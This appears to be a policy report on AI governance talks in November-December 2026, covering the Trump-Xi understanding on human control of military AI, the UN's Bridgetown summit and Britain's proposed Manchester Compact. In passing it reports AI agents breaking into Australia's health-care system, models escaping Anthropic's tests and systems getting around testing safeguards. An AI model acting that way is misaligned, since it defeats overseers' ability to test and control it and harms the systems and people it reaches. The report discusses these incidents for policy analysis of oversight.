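Trump opposes global AI rules, yet his administration sets conditions on who may use powerful computers in places such as Jakarta or São Paulo. Those conditions are already a form of cross-border AI governance, and the other countries have no vote on them.

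### Trump and Xi on 19 November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the summit, their third meeting of the year. Ng reports that they hugged briefly and opened with friendly remarks but did not resolve their disputes over trade and technology. Their public statements on AI differed much more than their manner suggested.

Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He particularly objected to global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported in *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Xi called on the United States and China to deal with AI's security risks together and keep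 the technology under human control.

Trump then told NBC that he and Xi had agreed on AI guardrails after all. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails." He also said "we didn't get into the definition" of "minimum". These quotations may be slightly inexact. BigGo Finance converts its dollar figures into yen, so its text may be a translation from Japanese, and its version of Trump's remark about regulation differs from Bloomberg's.

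Bessent, who had been on the trip, provided better evidence. He told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, adds that the agreement included other safeguards but does not list them, and no one else has described them. Reuters thus confirms that the leaders reached an understanding on AI, but not that they used the phrase "minimum guardrails".

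Bessent's descriptions of it do not quite match. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that super intelligence makes. He then said it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would cover a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile, but the other two probably would not. None of the three versions specifies how much a human has to do, so an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets would count as involved despite having little control.

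In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Checking compliance would be extremely hard. An inspector can count missiles, but to find out whether a person or a program chose a target, the inspector would have to see software and procedures that no army would show a rival.

Still, the promise has some value. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 only that humans should control nuclear weapons, and this understanding extends the principle to conventional forces. The American armed forces would probably have to change little, since their policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. But the promise can help if it gives officers on both sides a reason to call each other before trusting a machine's warning of attack.

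Trump could reject regulation and accept guardrails on the same day because the military understanding limits what the two governments do with AI, but not what OpenAI or a Chinese developer may build, test or release.

On the same day, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia for 90 minutes, and the three issued a joint declaration. EconoTimes lists its subjects as UN reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and talks on nuclear risk. AI is not among them. What is known about the leaders' agreement on AI comes from American interviews.

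### Each government's reasons

Bessent, making the American case, called the technological lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said cyberattackers were already using. On this view, a rule that slows American companies makes everyone less safe because China would then have the stronger systems. The argument has some force, since a defender with the better model can find and fix flaws first.

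However, a lead does not protect against failures in the leader's own systems. The agent that got into Australia's health-care system and the models that broke out of Anthropic's tests were all American, so a longer lead would not have prevented those failures. The argument also holds only if the lead lasts, and Chinese developers were only months behind.

China's stated reasons are that AI should remain under human control, benefit everyone and not fall into the wrong hands. It also has interests that it mentions less often. Because China is behind in AI, it would gain more than the leader from rules that slow everyone down. It would also like the chip restrictions to end, and a large part in writing global standards would help Chinese companies sell abroad.

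Those interests do not make the offer insincere, just as American export interests do not disprove the case against regulation. A more practical reason for doubt is that Chinese leaders have mostly stated principles. Xi could have tested Trump's position by naming one kind of incident that China would report within, say, 48 hours if the United States did the same, but nothing in the reports from Shenzhen suggests that he did.

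George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, told Ng that both sides might want to start with "something relatively easy" and build trust from there. He was talking about farm trade, but the remark also fits AI. The military promise was easy because nobody has to prove that they are keeping it. A small exchange of incident reports would be harder, but it would build more trust because each side could see whether the other had sent anything.

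### Measured against Carney's request

Carney had made his request only the day before, on 18 November, too late to expect an answer by then. The reports do not say that Trump and Xi discussed his ideas. But the comparison shows that the two governments that mattered most were far from what he wanted.

| What Carney raised | Where it stood after 19 November |
|---|---|
| Frameworks for global governance | No new one; Trump opposed robust regulation and APEC's text was voluntary |
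| Ways to monitor AI | Absent from the APEC declaration; a possible subject for the US-China dialogue |
| Sharing lessons from AI incidents | Absent from the APEC declaration; a possible subject for the US-China dialogue |
| Economic risks | APEC statement on jobs and training, with yearly progress reports |
| Biological risks | Not named, though "deliberate misuse" of AI could include them |
| Risks to democracy | Not mentioned in the APEC declaration |
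| Human dignity | At most indirect: human control of major military action, and APEC's support for decent work |

The Super Intelligence Dialogue came closest to what Carney had in mind. If it met regularly, American and Chinese officials could use it to warn each other about incidents. But it has only two members, so Canada would learn of a warning only if one of them passed it on.

The most disappointing result is that the APEC text omits incident sharing, which neither great power's stated position rules out. Trump objected to regulation, but exchanging incident reports would not regulate anyone. Wang wanted common rules, and a common definition of an incident would be a natural first step. Canada could raise incident sharing at the AI policy dialogue that APEC members promised in Chengdu. Their statement allows the dialogue to cover "other emerging issues", and officials could start comparing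 incidents without waiting for another leaders' declaration.

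## From Shenzhen to the UN and the G20, 20 November to early December 2026

In the two weeks after Carney's press conference, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments for a global framework on AI risk, and British prime minister Andy Burnham said he would seek an AI safety agreement through the G20. Both proposals resemble Carney's, but neither resulted from it. Guterres spoke at a summit that the UN and Barbados were already preparing, and Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's G20 agenda.

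### Carney and the September appeal

Carney's influence on these events is easier to trace to September than to the Shenzhen summit. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes how Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Carney about a plan for new controls on AI. Støre said Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, Carney discussed AI regulation with President Macron on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, the French islands off Newfoundland.

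The plan became *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a two-page paper. Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published it on 21 September, and Carney signed it. The paper argues that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and suggests a global supervisory regime. It also mentions recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and exploiting vulnerabilities.

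By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News article. In it, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, says the Barbados summit builds on the momentum of the appeal and of Macron's Paris Call. He does not mention Carney's remarks, made two days earlier. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne later said the summit had heeded the appeal. Ranne had an obvious interest in saying so, but Gill's account also suggests that the appeal influenced the summit.

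Carney was therefore one of more than 30 signatories to a text that two other leaders wrote. Zeff and colleagues describe the group behind the September push as a club of Western leaders, so Carney's contribution in Shenzhen was to raise the subject with Xi.

### Guterres's framework

The summit met on 23 November in Bridgetown, Barbados. Guterres, its co-host, called on UN members to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that he wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage these things alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds the one-year deadline.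 It also reports that he said more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another. This point is very close to Carney's second starting point.

Gill had said beforehand that the UN wanted a document countries could use to build their own safety institutions. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said. The United States already has a similar document with almost the same name, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which its standards agency, NIST, published in January 2023. That precedent should make the format less alarming to Washington. But NIST published its framework about two years after Congress ordered it, which is twice as long as Guterres has given 193 governments.

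Such a document seems unlikely to provide the independent oversight Guterres wants. He told the Security Council on 24 November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that AI should meet the same standard. Aviation regulators can ground an airliner and medicines regulators can take a drug off the market, but a framework that is not regulation would give nobody that power over an AI model. Unless national governments also pass laws, oversight would be limited to experts examining what companies agree to show them.

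Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres also told the Security Council he wanted governments to use the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the UN's scientific panel to build cooperation. Neither has a mandate to negotiate, and the Dialogue has only one authorised session left, in May 2027, halfway to the deadline. The General Assembly has not yet assigned anyone to draft the framework.

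Guterres will not be in office to press for the deadline, because his term ends on 31 December 2026. His successor could adopt it or let it pass.

### Who answered

The UN had expected about 150 participants in Bridgetown, in person and online, including a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts. It planned no negotiated text, so neither the United States nor China had to accept or reject one.

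Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and Guterres's co-host, went further than he did. She agreed, when asked, that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale.

The switch would work for a service that the Barbadian government buys and the company runs on its own computers. It would not stop an agent that someone else operates from another country, which is the more likely way for a bank to be hacked. Making the company pay would cover that case, but only if a Barbadian court could collect from an American or Chinese firm with no assets on the island. Small states would probably need other governments' help to collect, which gives them a stronger interest in common rules than Canada has.

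Macron said in a video message that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get market access. This was the most forceful idea at the summit, because AI companies would be very reluctant to lose their customers in France and its neighbours. However, the Call's commitments are loose enough that a company could sign, keep its access and change very little. Access to the European market is also largely up to the EU, not France alone.

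The Call was gaining support. The Dutch government had listed nine governments on 10 November, Gill counted 17 on 20 November, and by the time of the summit Macron claimed 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

Much of the discussion in Bridgetown focused on access to AI rather than control over it. Participants proposed regional pools of AI processors so that every country would have at least some computing power, and the summit's Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in poorer countries' AI abilities. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but that it also needed to spread faster in developing countries.

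Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said rich countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. This gap matters for incident sharing because a warning about a dangerous AI agent is of little use to a government with no one on duty to read it. Carney's proposal, as news agencies reported it, does not include the cost of staffing these teams. If Canada wants incident sharing to be global, some of the money will have to pay for people who can act on the reports.

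### Britain's Manchester Compact

Burnham set out his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of parliament who question the prime minister. He wants the G20 to agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) gives Manchester as the site of the 2027 summit.

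Burnham's reason for urgency was his fear that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which was not among the four dangers Carney had named. He published a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute said AI might come to advance faster than people's ability to control it, though the institute was "highly uncertain" about this. He also told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. However, victims often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, and some of the rise may come from people looking harder for signs of it.

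According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The middle two cover most of what Carney suggested in Shenzhen. Burnham added a forum, a country to organise the work, and a year in which to finish it, all of which Carney had left out. He also promised that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and offered its expertise to other countries.

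Checking by independent experts will be difficult even in Britain. In a transcript published the same day, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggests that the experts might be embedded in the laboratories. Liam Byrne, a Labour member of parliament, said Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the laboratories would go along with the principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry had told him they were worried and wanted governments to intervene. But a company can sincerely want intervention and still want to choose what outsiders publish, so embedded experts need a right to report their findings to the government.

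The fourth guardrail may cause the most trouble with China. Burnham said developers should concentrate their models in the hands of good actors, whereas China promotes models that anyone can download. For Beijing to sign a text, it would probably have to exempt such models or, as APEC's members did in Chengdu, ask only for better safeguards on them.

Burnham was careful about his language with Washington. He borrowed the word "guardrails" from Trump and told the committee that it would help if everyone talked "the same language". Shared language may not be enough. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists obstacles including American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable.

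### Miami and the meetings after it

The G20 summit, which Trump will host near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, has the tightest timetable, coming two weeks after Burnham's announcement. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that the White House would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Trump has since become more open to guardrails, but in Shenzhen he repeated his opposition to robust regulation.

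This is a bigger problem for Carney than for Burnham, because the "technology stability" organisation Carney proposed in September is the kind of body the White House wants to prevent. The British announcement describes principles and standards but does not propose a new organisation.

| Meeting | Date and host | The US and China | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 summit | 14-15 December 2026, United States | The US hosts; China is a member | A non-binding declaration |
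| UN Global Dialogue | May 2027, New York | Open to both; both took part in July 2026 | Nothing binding; it exists to discuss |
| Fifth AI summit | 2027, Switzerland | Both signed the declaration at the fourth | A voluntary declaration and company pledges |
| G20 summit | 2027, Britain | Both are members | The Manchester Compact, which would not be a treaty |

Leaders of G20 members do not always attend its summits. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and Xi sent Premier Li Qiang in his place. The other members adopted a declaration without the United States, so Burnham could in principle finish a compact the same way. That compact would resemble the Paris Call, with many signatures but not that of the country whose companies build the strongest models.

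Canada has a seat at both G20 summits, and the coming change in the G7 presidency gives it reason to use them. In September, BNN Bloomberg reported, Evan Solomon was promoting an AI safety organisation to his G7 counterparts. The United States, which opposes new AI bodies, takes over the presidency from France in January 2027 and is unlikely to put one on the agenda. Ottawa could instead offer to draft the part of the Manchester Compact on incident reporting, which would require neither a new organisation nor a Canadian frontier laboratory. The partnership with China would also give Canadian officials a chance to find out what wording Beijing could accept.

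A British G20 chair has an encouraging precedent. G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board, Carney's model for governing AI, at a summit in London in April 2009. But they met seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when every government there was already dealing with damage from the lack of common rules.
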